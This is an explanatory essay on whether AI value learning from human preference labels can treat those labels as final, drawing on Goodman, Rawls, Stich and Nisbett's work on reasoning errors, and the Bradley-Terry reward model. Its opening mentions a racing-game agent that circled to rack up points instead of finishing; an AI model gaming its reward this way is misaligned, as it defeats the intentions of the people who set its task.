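# Can value learning stop at human judgements? Reasoning errors, reflective equilibrium and preference labels

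## What does it mean to stop value learning at human judgements?

In value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their choices, ratings or statements, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. The approach responds to the fact that people are bad at writing down exactly what they want. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in a racing game called CoastRunners. The agent went in circles, scored highly and never finished the race. A system that learned from people what counts as a good race might avoid that failure, but it would then depend on human judgements, which can be wrong.

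Designers therefore have to decide how far to rely on those judgements. When a person judges one outcome better than another, the system can accept that judgement as final, or the judgement can be checked further. Philosophers faced a version of this choice long before machine learning. One of their best-known proposals is reflective equilibrium, the view that our general rules and our judgements about particular cases are justified once we have revised each in light of the other until they agree.

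### The regress, and Goodman's way out of it

People usually justify one belief with another, and can then be asked to justify that one, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes two ways to end this regress. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs, so the chain of justification can stop at them. Coherentists reject the chain and hold that beliefs support one another as members of a system. Moral judgements face the same regress. Someone who doubts her verdict on a case can test it against a principle, a similar case or her view of her own reliability, but each of these is another judgement of hers.

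The American philosopher Nelson Goodman developed the procedure behind reflective equilibrium while writing about prediction, not ethics. In *The New Riddle of Induction* (1955) he took up David Hume's question of what entitles us to infer unobserved cases from observed ones, as when we expect bread to nourish us tomorrow because it always has. Goodman began with the easier case of deduction. We justify a deductive argument by showing that it follows a valid rule, and we can do so without knowing whether its conclusion is true. Goodman argued that a rule is valid if it fits the particular inferences that we actually make and are prepared to stand by. He rejected the traditional views that rules follow from self-evident axioms or from the nature of the human mind.

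The rule "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" licenses the argument that if it rained the street is wet, the street is wet, and so it rained. Most people reject that inference as soon as they think of a burst pipe, and they drop the rule. Sometimes we instead give up an inference because it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this looks circular, since rules justify inferences and inferences justify rules. He thought the circle was virtuous because we adjust rules and inferences to each other, and "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either". He then applied the same account to induction.

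Goodman compared the process to defining a word. A definition of "fish" has to cover most of what people already call fish, but we accept one that excludes whales because it is more useful. So accepted practice guides the rule without dictating every case. Still, Goodman held that once someone has accurately described which inductions count as valid in our adjusted practice, there is nothing left to justify. Whether a rule is justified therefore depends heavily on what people in fact accept, and Stich and Nisbett (1980), in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning*, later argued that plainly faulty rules can pass his test. They also noted that Goodman offers no guidance on which should give way when an inference we cannot resist conflicts with a rule we cannot bear to change.

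### Rawls and considered judgements

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, applied the procedure to ethics and named its end state "reflective equilibrium". In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he credits Goodman with parallel remarks about logic and induction. But Rawls is more selective than Goodman about which judgements to start from. He wants "considered judgements", those in which our moral capacities are most likely to show without distortion. The person judging must be able to reach a correct decision, have the opportunity to reach one and want to. We can set aside judgements that we make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when we stand to gain from the answer.

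These conditions concern only how a person judges, so someone calm, informed and disinterested can still be confidently wrong. Rawls expected considered judgements to contain some "irregularities and distortions" and therefore treated even the firmest as provisional. He wrote that we are sure religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and expect any theory of justice to agree, but that we are much less sure about the right distribution of wealth and may want a theory to guide us there.

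An example shows how this adjustment works. Ruth believes that one should never break a promise. The rule fits her judgement that a colleague was wrong to cancel a promised lift to the airport because he had received a better invitation, but it conflicts with her judgement that she was right to miss a dinner she had promised to attend in order to drive an injured cyclist to hospital. She will not give up the second judgement, so she amends the rule to allow breaking a promise only if keeping it would leave somebody in serious danger. Then she remembers that she promised to repay forty pounds to a wealthy cousin, who has forgotten the loan. She had thought it harmless to say nothing, but the amended rule forbids it. She could add an exception for promises whose breach does the other person little harm, but that might also excuse her colleague, since the person he let down could easily afford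 a taxi. She therefore keeps the rule and gives up her judgement about the loan, partly because she can see that the prospect of gaining forty pounds distorted it.

If Ruth stops here, she is in *narrow* reflective equilibrium. She has found a rule that fits her initial judgements, with some adjustments. To reach *wide* reflective equilibrium, she must also consider rules that did not occur to her at first, and the arguments for them. One rival rule is to keep a promise only when doing so does the most good overall. She might ask what would happen to promising if everyone reasoned like that, or whether psychology gives her grounds to distrust her sense that a forgotten debt matters less. She may keep her original rule with better reasons, or adopt the rival and change her mind about the colleague, the case that had seemed easiest to judge. Rawls thought moral philosophy was concerned with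 the wide kind, in which a person's sense of justice may change radically. He doubted that anyone could complete it, since nobody can examine every possible conception of justice and every relevant argument.

Rawls himself draws a contrast with physics. An astronomer who dislikes an accurate account of the planets' motions cannot change the motions to suit a more attractive theory. Ruth's data are her own judgements, which she can change, and sometimes should, when she finds a principle attractive.

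Most philosophers read reflective equilibrium as a coherentist answer to the regress, in which justification comes from the whole system of judgements, rules and background theories. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that principles and theories affect the outcome only if the person deliberating comes to accept them, so even the widest reflection depends on someone's judgement at every step. Rawls left open whether a unique equilibrium exists, and whether the "resting point, if any" depends on where a person starts or on the order in which she reflects. He also said that further reflection could upset an equilibrium once reached, so it stops the regress only provisionally.

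### How a system learns from preference labels

The most familiar form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), developers have since supplemented it with other techniques, but it remains the basis for getting human values into AI. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) describes the usual sequence for training a language model, a system that generates text. The simplest version of this sequence has four steps.

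A language model produces two outputs for the same prompt. For example, if the prompt is a medical question, output A might answer it accurately with some caution, while output B answers it fluently but gets a fact wrong. A human rater then compares them and records which is better. This record is called a preference label, and it normally leaves out the rater's reasons.

The third step uses many such labels to train a *reward model*, a separate model that gives any output a numerical score. Labels contain no scores, only choices, so the developers need an assumption that connects the two. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

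P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two outputs and e is about 2.718. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 0.73, so the reward model in effect predicts that about 73 in 100 raters will choose A. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 12 and 11 also give about 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5.

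Training runs the calculation in reverse, adjusting the scores until the labels that raters gave become as probable as possible. Each label for A over B pushes A's score up and B's down, and the push is larger when the reward model had scored B higher. If 73 per cent of a large group prefer A, the best-fitting difference between the scores is about 1. If raters split evenly, the two outputs receive equal scores, whether the raters found them equally good or half were certain that A was better and half were certain that B was.

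In the final step, optimisation, the language model generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Raters need not look at these outputs. Whatever pattern the reward model learned from their earlier choices replaces their judgement, even on questions no rater has seen.

### Random and systematic error

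Raters make mistakes in the second step, and some mistakes do far more damage than others. Suppose the accurate answer, A, is better than B by exactly 1 point on the reward model's scale, but 27 per cent of raters choose B because they are hurried and their attention wanders. If their slips are independent and favour neither side, the error is random, and the Bradley-Terry formula already allows for it. The share of labels for A will typically miss 73 per cent by about four percentage points in a sample of 100, and by less than half a percentage point in a sample of 10,000. The fitted difference settles near its true value of 1, and the reward model ranks the accurate answer first despite these errors.

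Now suppose that the raters all favour a confident tone, and that each unknowingly credits B with an extra 1.5 points for it. B then looks half a point better than A to them, and the formula puts the share choosing A at about 38 per cent. Collecting 10,000 labels will only give the developers a more precise estimate that the inaccurate answer is better by half a point. This error is systematic, meaning that it goes in the same direction across people or occasions, so averaging does not remove it. New raters help only if they do not share the bias.

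The confident tone is an invented example. How biased real labels are is an empirical question, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that raters' judgements are inconsistent in a systematic and directionally biased way.

### Evidence, definition and stopping point

When we call a label wrong, as we did in the example above, we assume a view of what a human judgement is for. A learner can give a judgement any of three roles, which people often fail to distinguish.

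A judgement can be *evidence* about what is valuable, much as a witness's statement is evidence about a crime. The witness usually helps, but a careful investigator will check whether she was standing where she could see clearly. In an example from *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), a labeller prefers the quicker of two paths for an agent because she believes the agent will act optimally after training. If she is wrong and the trained agent handles that path badly, her label can contribute to a catastrophe. Someone who treats the label as evidence can ask what she believed and discount her choice accordingly.

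A judgement can also *define* what is valuable, as votes define who wins an election. Winning means receiving the most valid votes, so the votes are not evidence of a result that already existed. A clerk can misrecord a vote, but the voters as a body cannot be wrong about who won. If labels define value in this way, output B in the example is the better answer, and A never had a true 1-point advantage for the raters to miss.

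A judgement can also be the *stopping point*, where checking ends. A final court of appeal's ruling closes the case, for example, but lawyers can still call the ruling mistaken without contradicting themselves. A designer might stop at human judgements because nothing better is available, because further checks cost too much, or because people ought to have the last word about their own affairs. None of these reasons implies that the judgements are correct. Anyone who thinks that judgements define value will also stop there, since on that view there is nothing further to check, but a designer can stop there without accepting that definition.

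Neuman (2026) argues in *Justice After Identity* that human preferences are evidence about how an AI system should behave, but "they are not its final standard", because they may be inconsistent, misinformed or sensitive to framing. Gabriel also warns that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, since people could be mistaken. But he grants that in practice designers can align a system only with some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself. These two points are compatible, because a system may have to work from what people believe while its designers keep asking whether those beliefs are sound.

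Machine-learning engineers often use human judgements as the stopping point without saying so. They call human ratings "ground truth" and measure a model's errors against them. The third step of basic RLHF compares the reward model's predictions only with the labels, so the labels are the stopping point for that step even if the engineers doubt their accuracy. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* finds the same reliance on human judgement in benchmarks, content moderation and the harm ratings that testers assign. A developer who checks a trained model against a benchmark may therefore be checking one set of human ratings against another.

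A system trained on labels stops earlier than Rawls did. A raw label is not in reflective equilibrium, narrow or wide, because nobody has compared it with a rule and considered changing either. Brophy distinguishes spontaneous moral reactions from considered judgements, which are those that remain after filtering out any due to haste, self-interest or cognitive error. A label may not have passed even that filter. Developers often give raters written instructions on what to prefer, and a rater who follows them applies a rule to a case, which is half of Ruth's procedure. But Ruth also changed the rule when the case of the injured cyclist seemed clear enough to justify it. A rater who can only choose between two outputs cannot do that, and any revision of the instructions falls to the developers, who bring their own judgements.

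## How do reasoning errors tell against reflective equilibrium?

On Goodman's account, a rule is valid if it fits the inferences that people make and accept, so the account is only as good as those inferences. By the late 1970s psychologists had described many situations in which people reason badly and tend to make the same mistake. The philosopher Stich and the psychologist Nisbett used these findings to argue that Goodman was wrong about what justifies a rule.

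### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A rule of inference is justified if it agrees with the inferences that people make and accept, as Goodman held.
2. Some people regularly reason by a particular faulty rule, and accept that rule when somebody states it to them.
3. On Goodman's account, the rule is therefore justified for those people, and so are the inferences they draw with it.
4. But the rule is invalid, and nobody who sees why would call it justified.

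If this is right, agreement between a rule and people's practice is not enough to justify the rule. A defender of Goodman can reply that people would drop the faulty rule if they thought about it properly, so it never really agreed with their practice. Or she can accept that the rule is justified for them.

How much damage the argument does depends on what Goodman was claiming. Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, applies the distinction between definition and evidence to rules of reasoning. Goodman may have meant that being justified simply is being in reflective equilibrium, much as being a triangle is being a closed plane figure with three sides. Or he may have meant that equilibrium is only good evidence that a rule is valid, and validity is something else. A single bad rule in equilibrium refutes the definition, but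 it does much less harm to the claim about evidence, because good evidence can sometimes mislead. Stich thinks Goodman meant the definition, and attacks that view.

### The gambler's fallacy

Suppose a man has spent the evening betting on one number at roulette and losing. He might reasonably suspect that the wheel is crooked. If he can rule that out, he should think his number is as likely on the next spin as it was on the first. Instead he grows more certain that it is about to come up. Stich and Nisbett take him to be following the rule that, in a fair game, an outcome becomes more probable the longer it has failed to occur.

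They report a reviewer's suggestion about why the rule appeals to people. Someone waiting for a lift is right to think that the longer she has waited, the more likely it is to arrive in the next few seconds, because a working lift is making its rounds of the floors. The gambler may be applying the same sensible habit to a wheel, where past spins don't affect the next one.

A thoughtful person can also state the fallacy explicitly and believe it. In *Elements of Logic*, an 1850s manual for college students, Henry Coppée wrote that if one face of a die has not appeared in many throws, its chances grow "stronger and stronger" until they come close to certainty. Coppée taught at the University of Pennsylvania. Stich and Nisbett say he held the same chair as Goodman, though the title page of the 1858 edition lists him as professor of English literature.

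The passage is partly right. Before anyone throws, the chance of at least one six in ten throws is 1 − (5/6)^10, or about 84 per cent, and in twenty throws it is about 97 per cent, so the chance does approach certainty as the planned number of throws rises. But Coppée treats the rising chance for a whole series as if it applied to the next throw. After nineteen throws without a six, the chance of a six on the twentieth is still one in six.

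Two pages later, Coppée gives a correct rule: divide the number of favourable chances by the total number of chances. For a six on a fair die, this gives one in six, whatever the earlier rolls were. He even warns that people who frequent gaming houses ruin themselves through an ignorant reliance on the doctrine of chances. So his book is good evidence that a teacher of logic can endorse the gambler's fallacy as a general principle, but not that the fallacy would survive comparison with his other rules, because he seems never to have compared them.

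### Regression to the mean

The next case is a quiz question. Tall people generally have tall parents, with exceptions. In families where the father is taller than 94 per cent of men and the mother is taller than 94 per cent of women, will the children, on average, be above the 95th percentile for height, below it, or about level with it? Stich and Nisbett report that most people answer "about level", but the children will, on average, be below the 95th percentile.

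Very tall people usually owe some of their height to causes they do not pass on, such as a good diet in childhood or a lucky combination of genes. Their children can expect only an average share of that luck. Suppose both parents are 12 centimetres taller than the average for their sex, and parents typically pass on two thirds of such an advantage. The children will then average 8 centimetres above the norm, still tall but less exceptional. Some will outgrow their parents, but more will fall short. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever two quantities are imperfectly correlated.

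The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people ignore regression to the mean across a wide range of predictions. When people predicted students' grades from their IQ, or career success from success in graduate school, they expected someone far above average on one measure to be just as far above average on the other. When researchers asked for the principle behind these predictions, people gave rules that also left out regression. Stich and Nisbett can therefore point to a case where people's predictions and the rules they state for them contain the same error.

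### Judging whether a treatment works

Aunt Maude has terrible backaches. She visits Dr Snapbone, and three months later the pain has gone. Uncle Rupert concludes that Snapbone's treatment helps. But Rupert does not know how many people with bad backs recover without treatment, or how many of Snapbone's patients stay ill, so he cannot tell whether the treatment helps.

Stich and Nisbett invented this family, but they cite experiments by Smedslund and by Ward and Jenkins in which many people made Rupert's mistake even with the missing figures in front of them. The data looked like this, with the last column added here:

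| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 581 | 83 | 581 / 664 = 87.5% |
| No treatment | 287 | 41 | 287 / 328 = 87.5% |

Patients recovered exactly as often without the treatment as with it, so the table gives no reason to think that the treatment does anything. Many subjects nevertheless concluded that it improved a patient's chances. Some pointed to the 581 cures, but the top row has about twice as many cures only because it has about twice as many patients. Others reasoned a little more carefully. They compared the 581 with the 83 and observed that most treated patients had recovered, but most untreated patients had recovered too, and in the same proportion.

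Neither group used the bottom row, and ignoring it can lead to the wrong recommendation. Suppose 320 of the 328 untreated patients had recovered, or 97.6 per cent. The treated patients would then have done worse than the untreated ones, yet someone who reads only the top row would still recommend the treatment. This reading relies on the rule that if B often follows A, then B is more likely after A than without it. According to Stich and Nisbett, the subjects in these experiments were prepared to endorse that rule.

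### Why agreement may not be necessary either

In most of these cases there is also a valid rule that people neither follow nor accept. The regression rule, for example, gives the right answer about the children of tall parents, but it strikes many people as wrong, and they do not reason by it. If a rule had to agree with people's practice to be justified, the regression rule would be unjustified for them. Stich and Nisbett conclude that agreement is not necessary for justification, just as it is not sufficient.

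They say little to support the claim that agreement is not necessary for justification, and it is less secure than the claim that agreement is not sufficient. We can agree that the regression rule is a good guide to heights and still doubt whether a person who finds it absurd, and has never heard the reasons for it, would be justified in relying on it. The first claim is more convincing when applied to rules than to the people who use them. But the main objection to Goodman depends only on agreement not being sufficient.

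### Do people endorse the rules they follow?

A researcher can see from someone's answers that he follows a rule. To learn whether he accepts it, she has to state the rule and ask him. To learn whether it is in reflective equilibrium for him, she has to find out whether he would keep it after comparing it with his other beliefs.

Stich and Nisbett have plenty of evidence that people follow faulty rules, but they admit to having less evidence that people endorse them. Some of their cases rest heavily on anecdotes and on conjecture about what more careful research would find, and some of the experiments they cite hardly examined what the subjects explicitly accepted. They argue that there is no reason to think people would have qualms about accepting these rules, but people do sometimes reject a rule when they hear it stated. Most of us, for example, give up "if P then Q; Q; therefore P" once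 we think of the burst pipe. The evidence of endorsement is weakest for the gambler's fallacy, where it consists of anecdotes and old textbooks such as Coppée's. It is stronger for regression and the cure table, because there the experimenters heard people explain their reasoning.

Stich later argued that the gap does not matter, though he expects further experiments to close it. He argues that if being justified simply means being in equilibrium, no one could hold an unjustified rule in equilibrium. But a community of gamblers could reflect on the gambler's fallacy and still accept it, and that possibility is enough to refute the definition.

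The reply succeeds against the definition, but it no longer uses facts about real people, which made the original argument interesting. An imaginary community gives us no evidence of how often actual reflection ends in error, and someone who treats equilibrium as evidence needs to know that. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?*, Stich repeats the argument from possibility and concedes that it is not a "knock-down argument".

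### Teaching people better, and teaching them worse

A defender of Goodman can grant that people follow these rules, and accept them when asked, but deny that the rules are in *stable* equilibrium. On this view, a rule is in stable equilibrium only if it survives careful comparison with a person's other rules and beliefs, including beliefs the person could be taught. A faulty rule would fail this test if reasonable people could learn that it was faulty.

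Stich and Nisbett agree that people often can learn this. In their experience, someone who accepts the gambler's fallacy will often drop it after a short conversation. They ask whether earlier throws of the dice causally affect later ones, and the person says no. Then they ask how a long run without a six could make a six more likely. The person cannot answer and becomes quite willing to believe that each throw is independent of earlier ones.

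But they also tried teaching the fallacy to a few people who rejected it. They told them that a fair coin must land heads about half the time in the long run, so after a run of heads some extra tails must follow to restore the balance. These people began to wonder whether they had been right to reject it.

The argument is mistaken, but seeing why takes a calculation. Suppose the first ten flips all land heads. If the coin is fair, the next 990 flips will include about 495 heads, for a total of 505 in 1,000 flips, or 50.5 per cent. After 10,000 flips the expected share is 50.05 per cent. The share approaches a half because the ten early heads become a smaller fraction of all the flips, and no surplus of tails is needed to cancel them.

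A student who has never seen that calculation might find the bad argument as convincing as the good one, especially if a professor presents it. Stich and Nisbett doubt that a valid rule has any advantage in the classroom over an invalid one that sounds plausible. They conclude that longer reflection need not have a single outcome, even for one person. The student might settle on the valid rule or the fallacy, depending on who guided her.

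The experiment behind this conclusion was small, and the experimenters stopped it before converting anyone to the fallacy, "for obvious moral reasons". It therefore showed only that people can be shaken. Their imagined student also hears only one side. It is much harder to believe that she would be as likely to accept the fallacy as to reject it if she heard the argument about restoring the balance, the question about causes and the calculation together.

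Still, a defender of Goodman now has to say which arguments people must hear before their agreement counts. The defender cannot say "the sound ones", because that would use validity to decide when agreement counts, and Goodman wanted to explain validity by what people accept after adjusting their rules and inferences.

### Is the fallacy justified for the gambler?

The other way to defend Goodman is to accept that a rule can be justified for one person and not for another. The gambler's fallacy is not justified for us, because we reject it. But the gambler has compared his rule with his practice and found that they agree, and on this view the rule has no further standard to meet. It is therefore justified for him, and Goodman never needed to claim more than that.

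Stich and Nisbett admit that they are "a bit hard put" to answer someone who denies what they had thought obvious. They reply that Goodman set out to explain what we mean when we call a rule justified, so his account has to fit how we use the word, and hardly anyone would call a craps player in Las Vegas justified in betting on the fallacy. They also say that the player does have a higher court to appeal to, because he could ask people who understand probability better, an idea they go on to develop.

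When Stich and Nisbett appeal to how we use the word "justified", they follow the procedure Goodman recommends. They test a general account against a judgement about a case, and drop the account because they are surer of the judgement. Their argument against relying on accepted judgements therefore relies on one itself. This does not defeat the argument, since they can say that Goodman's own method, applied to the word "justified", leads us to reject his definition.

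A bet gives us a reason to reject a gambler's rule that does not depend on how anyone uses the word "justified". Two dice come up seven one time in six. Suppose a player has watched ten throws without a seven and now believes the chance has risen to one in three. A casino offers him four dollars in winnings for each dollar he stakes on a seven. He expects to gain about 67 cents per dollar on average, but he will lose about 17. If he has thought about the question as carefully as he can, we may still want to say that he is not to blame, and perhaps the rule is justified for him in that sense, but he will lose money at the same rate whether or not we call it justified.

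Stich's opinion of this defence softened over time. In 1988 he had heard people offer it in conversation but knew of nobody who had defended it in print, and he did not take it seriously. In *Is Man a Rational Animal?* he reports that some philosophers think it captures one sense of a rather vague word, and he allows that this may not be completely untenable. But he objects that almost any rule, however bizarre, could then be rational for somebody.

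Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, rejects the proposal that the majority's way of reasoning is the correct one. He argues that if most people ignore regression to the mean, as seems very likely, then most people infer badly. He also compares "justified for them" with the idea that each person's moral theory is right for that person, which he finds unsatisfactory in ethics and even harder to accept about reasoning.

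### Does reflection stop too soon, or settle in the wrong place?

Suppose a woman has thought about the gambler's fallacy, compared it with the bets she makes and found nothing she wants to change. Her reflection may have *stopped too soon*. In that case she has, or could easily acquire, what she needs to see the mistake, and more time, argument or education would lead her to correct herself. Or her reflection may have *settled in the wrong place*. In that case her other beliefs support the fallacy, or at least do not conflict with it, and further reflection would leave her view unchanged or make her more confident in it.

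Coppée seems to have stopped reflecting too soon, since he gave the correct rule two pages later. So do the people who gave up the fallacy when Stich and Nisbett asked them about causes.

Experiments by the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird, which Stich describes, provide evidence both for and against reflective equilibrium. They showed people four cards, each with one half hidden, and asked which hidden halves they needed to see to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. The correct answer is the card with a visible circle on the left and the card with visibly no circle on the right, because a circle hidden on the left of that second card would break the rule. Only five of 128 university students got it right. When the rule was instead that a sealed envelope must carry a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose the correct envelopes.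 The two problems have the same structure, so people who can solve the stamp problem seem to have the reasoning they need for the circle problem, and might use it if someone pointed out the similarity.

The researchers also showed people their mistakes. Someone who had asked to see only the card with the visible circle might uncover the other relevant card and find a circle that broke the rule. Many people agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had not needed to look at it. We would expect this if their reflection had settled on a wrong answer.

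Beliefs can also persist after the evidence for them has been discredited. Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and their colleagues asked people to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones and gave them scores unrelated to their performance. The researchers then explained this and showed each person the instruction sheet that had fixed the score in advance. Compared with people given average scores, those given high scores still rated their own ability much higher, and those given low scores rated theirs lower. The study concerned beliefs about oneself rather than rules of inference, so it bears on reflective equilibrium only indirectly. But people test their rules against their beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be left over from evidence they know to be worthless.

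Rawls's conditions for considered judgements would not obviously remove such errors. Stich notes that the subjects in the best-known experiments on reasoning were ordinary people, often students, who were neither exhausted nor upset. Rawls also sets aside judgements we make hesitantly, but confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy. On fairly hard factual questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants, people who say they are 100 per cent sure are typically right about 80 per cent of the time. Neither warning them about overconfidence nor paying them for accuracy has a significant effect.

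The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If people stop reflecting too soon, they need to reflect more, and they can correct their judgements largely on their own. Stich is hopeful that they can, because he thinks that people acquire much of their ability to reason, as they acquire a language, and can improve it through education and practice. If reflection leads a person to the wrong judgement, the correction has to come from something she would not reach by reflecting for longer, such as a record of ten thousand throws. Some errors may need the first remedy and others the second. To find out which, a researcher would have to give people time and arguments and see what they conclude. Stich and Nisbett did this only informally, and later psychologists did it with more care.

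Regression may be the hardest of the three errors to correct by reflection. Stich and Nisbett suspect that because the valid rule is so counterintuitive, some invalid rules would be easier to teach and more stable once learned. If they are right, a person who revises her beliefs until nothing seems to need changing is more likely to end up with an invalid rule than the valid one.

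## Can reflective equilibrium be repaired?

A gambler can pass Goodman's test, because his rule fits his bets, and still lose money. A philosopher who wants to keep the test can change whose agreement counts, or which judgements and beliefs have to agree. If neither works, she can drop the test and judge a way of reasoning by how often it gets the right answer.

### Deferring to experts

Stich and Nisbett themselves suggested a repair, that a rule may be justified when it fits the reflective practice of the experts the gambler's society recognises, whether or not it fits his own. This gives the right answer in all their cases, because experts on inference reject the gambler's fallacy and accept regression to the mean. It also matches how educated people treat expertise. They write that a man is a fool if he insists that his theorem is valid when leading mathematicians say otherwise, and worse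 than a fool if he treats his child's leukaemia with a remedy that doctors dismiss.

They then rejected the proposal because of an argument they credit to the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A statistician might say, "I know the authorities reject this rule, but I have thought about it carefully and it is justified." She may be unwise, but we understand her. But if "justified" means "accepted by the experts on reflection", she is saying that the experts both accept and reject the rule. Anyone who knowingly disagreed with the experts would contradict herself, even if she were the first person to notice their mistake.

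To make room for this dissenter, Stich and Nisbett's final account says that to call a rule justified is to say that it fits the reflective practice of whichever people the speaker thinks appropriate. Most speakers have the recognised authorities in mind, but a dissenter may have only herself in mind.

The dissenter no longer contradicts herself, but if she calls the rule justified and the experts call it unjustified, both can now be right, because each side is talking about whether the rule fits the practice of the people it trusts. Stich and Nisbett reply that the two sides still disagree about whose judgement to heed, but they compare this to a political dispute, which may be settled by social power, personal style or historical accident. They accept that some disputes about justification will have no rational resolution.

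Earl Conee and Richard Feldman (1983), in *Stich and Nisbett on Justifying Inference Rules*, argued that this account faces much the same objections as the accounts it was meant to replace. If a group takes a charismatic but deranged guru as its authority on reasoning, the account implies that his followers are right when they call his rules justified, just as Goodman's account justified the gambler. Stich accepted the point in 1988 and extended it to recognised experts. A whole community of experts could come to endorse absurd rules under the influence of ideology or drugs. We could rule this out by defining experts as people who reason well, but that would assume what we wanted to explain.

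### The hot hand

Experts can make the same mistake even without the influence of gurus or drugs. Basketball players and fans have long believed in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky compared how often players scored after hits and after misses. They found no meaningful difference and concluded that the hot hand was an illusion. Experts accepted this kind of analysis for decades, until the economists Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo showed in 2018 that it was biased.

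The analysis relied on a rule that sounds obviously right. If a coin is fair and has no memory, then in the average sequence of flips, half of the flips that come straight after a head should be heads. We can test this on three flips, which have eight equally likely outcomes:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of those flips that are heads |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 2 | 1 |
| HHT | 2 | 1/2 |
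| HTH | 1 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 |
| THH | 1 | 1 |
| THT | 1 | 0 |
| TTH | 0 | no share to calculate |
| TTT | 0 | no share to calculate |

The shares in the six usable sequences add up to 2.5, so their average is 5/12, or about 42 per cent, although the coin is fair. If we pool the flips instead of averaging the sequences, four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads. The average is below 50 per cent because each sequence counts equally, even though HHH has two flips that follow a head and THT has only one.

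The bias shrinks in longer sequences but grows when researchers look at shots that follow a streak of several hits. A player whose shots were as independent as coin flips would therefore tend to look slightly worse after a streak. If he does equally well after hits and misses, that is some evidence of a hot hand. When Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for the bias, the data from the original study supported the hot hand, though fans may still be wrong about how strong it is.

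Miller and Sanjurjo were right when they first called the faulty rule unjustified, and anyone can confirm the three-flip case by writing out eight sequences. If justification were agreement with the experts, the rule would have been justified for as long as the experts accepted it, and Miller and Sanjurjo would have contradicted themselves. The experts had stopped reflecting too soon, much as Coppée did when he failed to compare his two rules about dice.

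The case is a much weaker objection to deference as a policy. A gambler who cannot do the calculation should still believe what statisticians tell him about roulette, since they are far more likely to be right than he is. But he is then treating their agreement as evidence, which can mislead. Checking the outcomes himself might not help either. Someone who recorded many sets of three coin flips, found the share of heads among the flips that followed a head in each set, and averaged those shares would get about 42 per cent. He might then commit the gambler's fallacy by concluding that a head makes a tail more likely on the next flip.

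### Are the errors only slips?

The British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen denied in 1981 that the experiments had found any defect in ordinary people's ability to reason. *Rationality Disputes* (Rysiew 2008) sets out his argument. Cohen held that we arrive at a theory of good reasoning through reflective equilibrium, and that such a theory "must be based ultimately on the data of human intuition". He concluded that when people reason badly in an experiment, the fault must lie in their performance on that occasion, not in the competence that all normal people share.

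Linguists use the same distinction. "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped" is grammatical, but most speakers struggle to follow it. They know the grammar, since they understand "the cat that the dog chased", but the longer sentence overloads their memory. Cohen can say something similar about people who give up the gambler's fallacy after a short conversation, or who solve the stamp problem but fail the same problem when it is about circles.

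An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman is harder for him. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy, worried about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Subjects ranked eight statements about her by probability. Of those with no training in statistics, 89 per cent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above "Linda is a bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description cannot be more probable. Graduate students of decision science at Stanford's business school knew much more about probability, but 85 per cent of them made the same mistake.

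The fact that so many people err in the same direction does not refute Cohen, since nearly everyone also stumbles over the mouse sentence. But he needs a way to tell which intuitions reveal a person's competence. A student may feel that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, and also accept that a combination is never more probable than one of its parts. Cohen would call the feeling a slip. If intuitions are the only data, it is unclear why the principle couldn't be the slip instead, unless the student gives up the feeling on reflection. Rysiew thinks most ordinary people would probably still commit the gambler's fallacy after this kind of reflection. He adds that when people do learn to avoid an error, this need not show that they tacitly knew the correct rule beforehand, since some may simply have been taught it.

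The comparison with grammar also fails in an important way, because gamblers can all be wrong about dice, while English speakers cannot all be wrong about English, which is whatever they collectively speak. Stich observes that most of us think one language is roughly as good as another and that we should use the one spoken around us. Few people would say that about ways of reasoning. If people acquire their reasoning from their culture as they acquire a language, they may also differ in competence. In *Collected Papers, Volume 2*, a review of Stich's essays, Winther (2013) notes that reflective equilibrium would then lose the universal authority philosophers usually give it.

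### Letting psychology into the equilibrium

Wide reflective equilibrium seems better able to handle these errors, because it lets physics and psychology count against a person's judgements. A gambler who feels strongly that a seven is due would have to consider a physical account of dice, in which one throw doesn't affect the next, and evidence that people have this feeling whether or not a seven has become more likely. He may still have the feeling, but he now has good reason to ignore it when he bets.

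Norman Daniels, the philosopher who did most to develop the wide version, added the condition that background theories must have some support besides the judgements they are meant to back up. Suppose the gambler defends his rule with a theory that luck evens out over an evening, and his only reason to believe the theory is his feeling about sevens. The theory then adds no support for the rule, because both rest on the same feeling. The physical account of dice meets Daniels's condition, since people can test it without consulting anyone's feelings about gambling.

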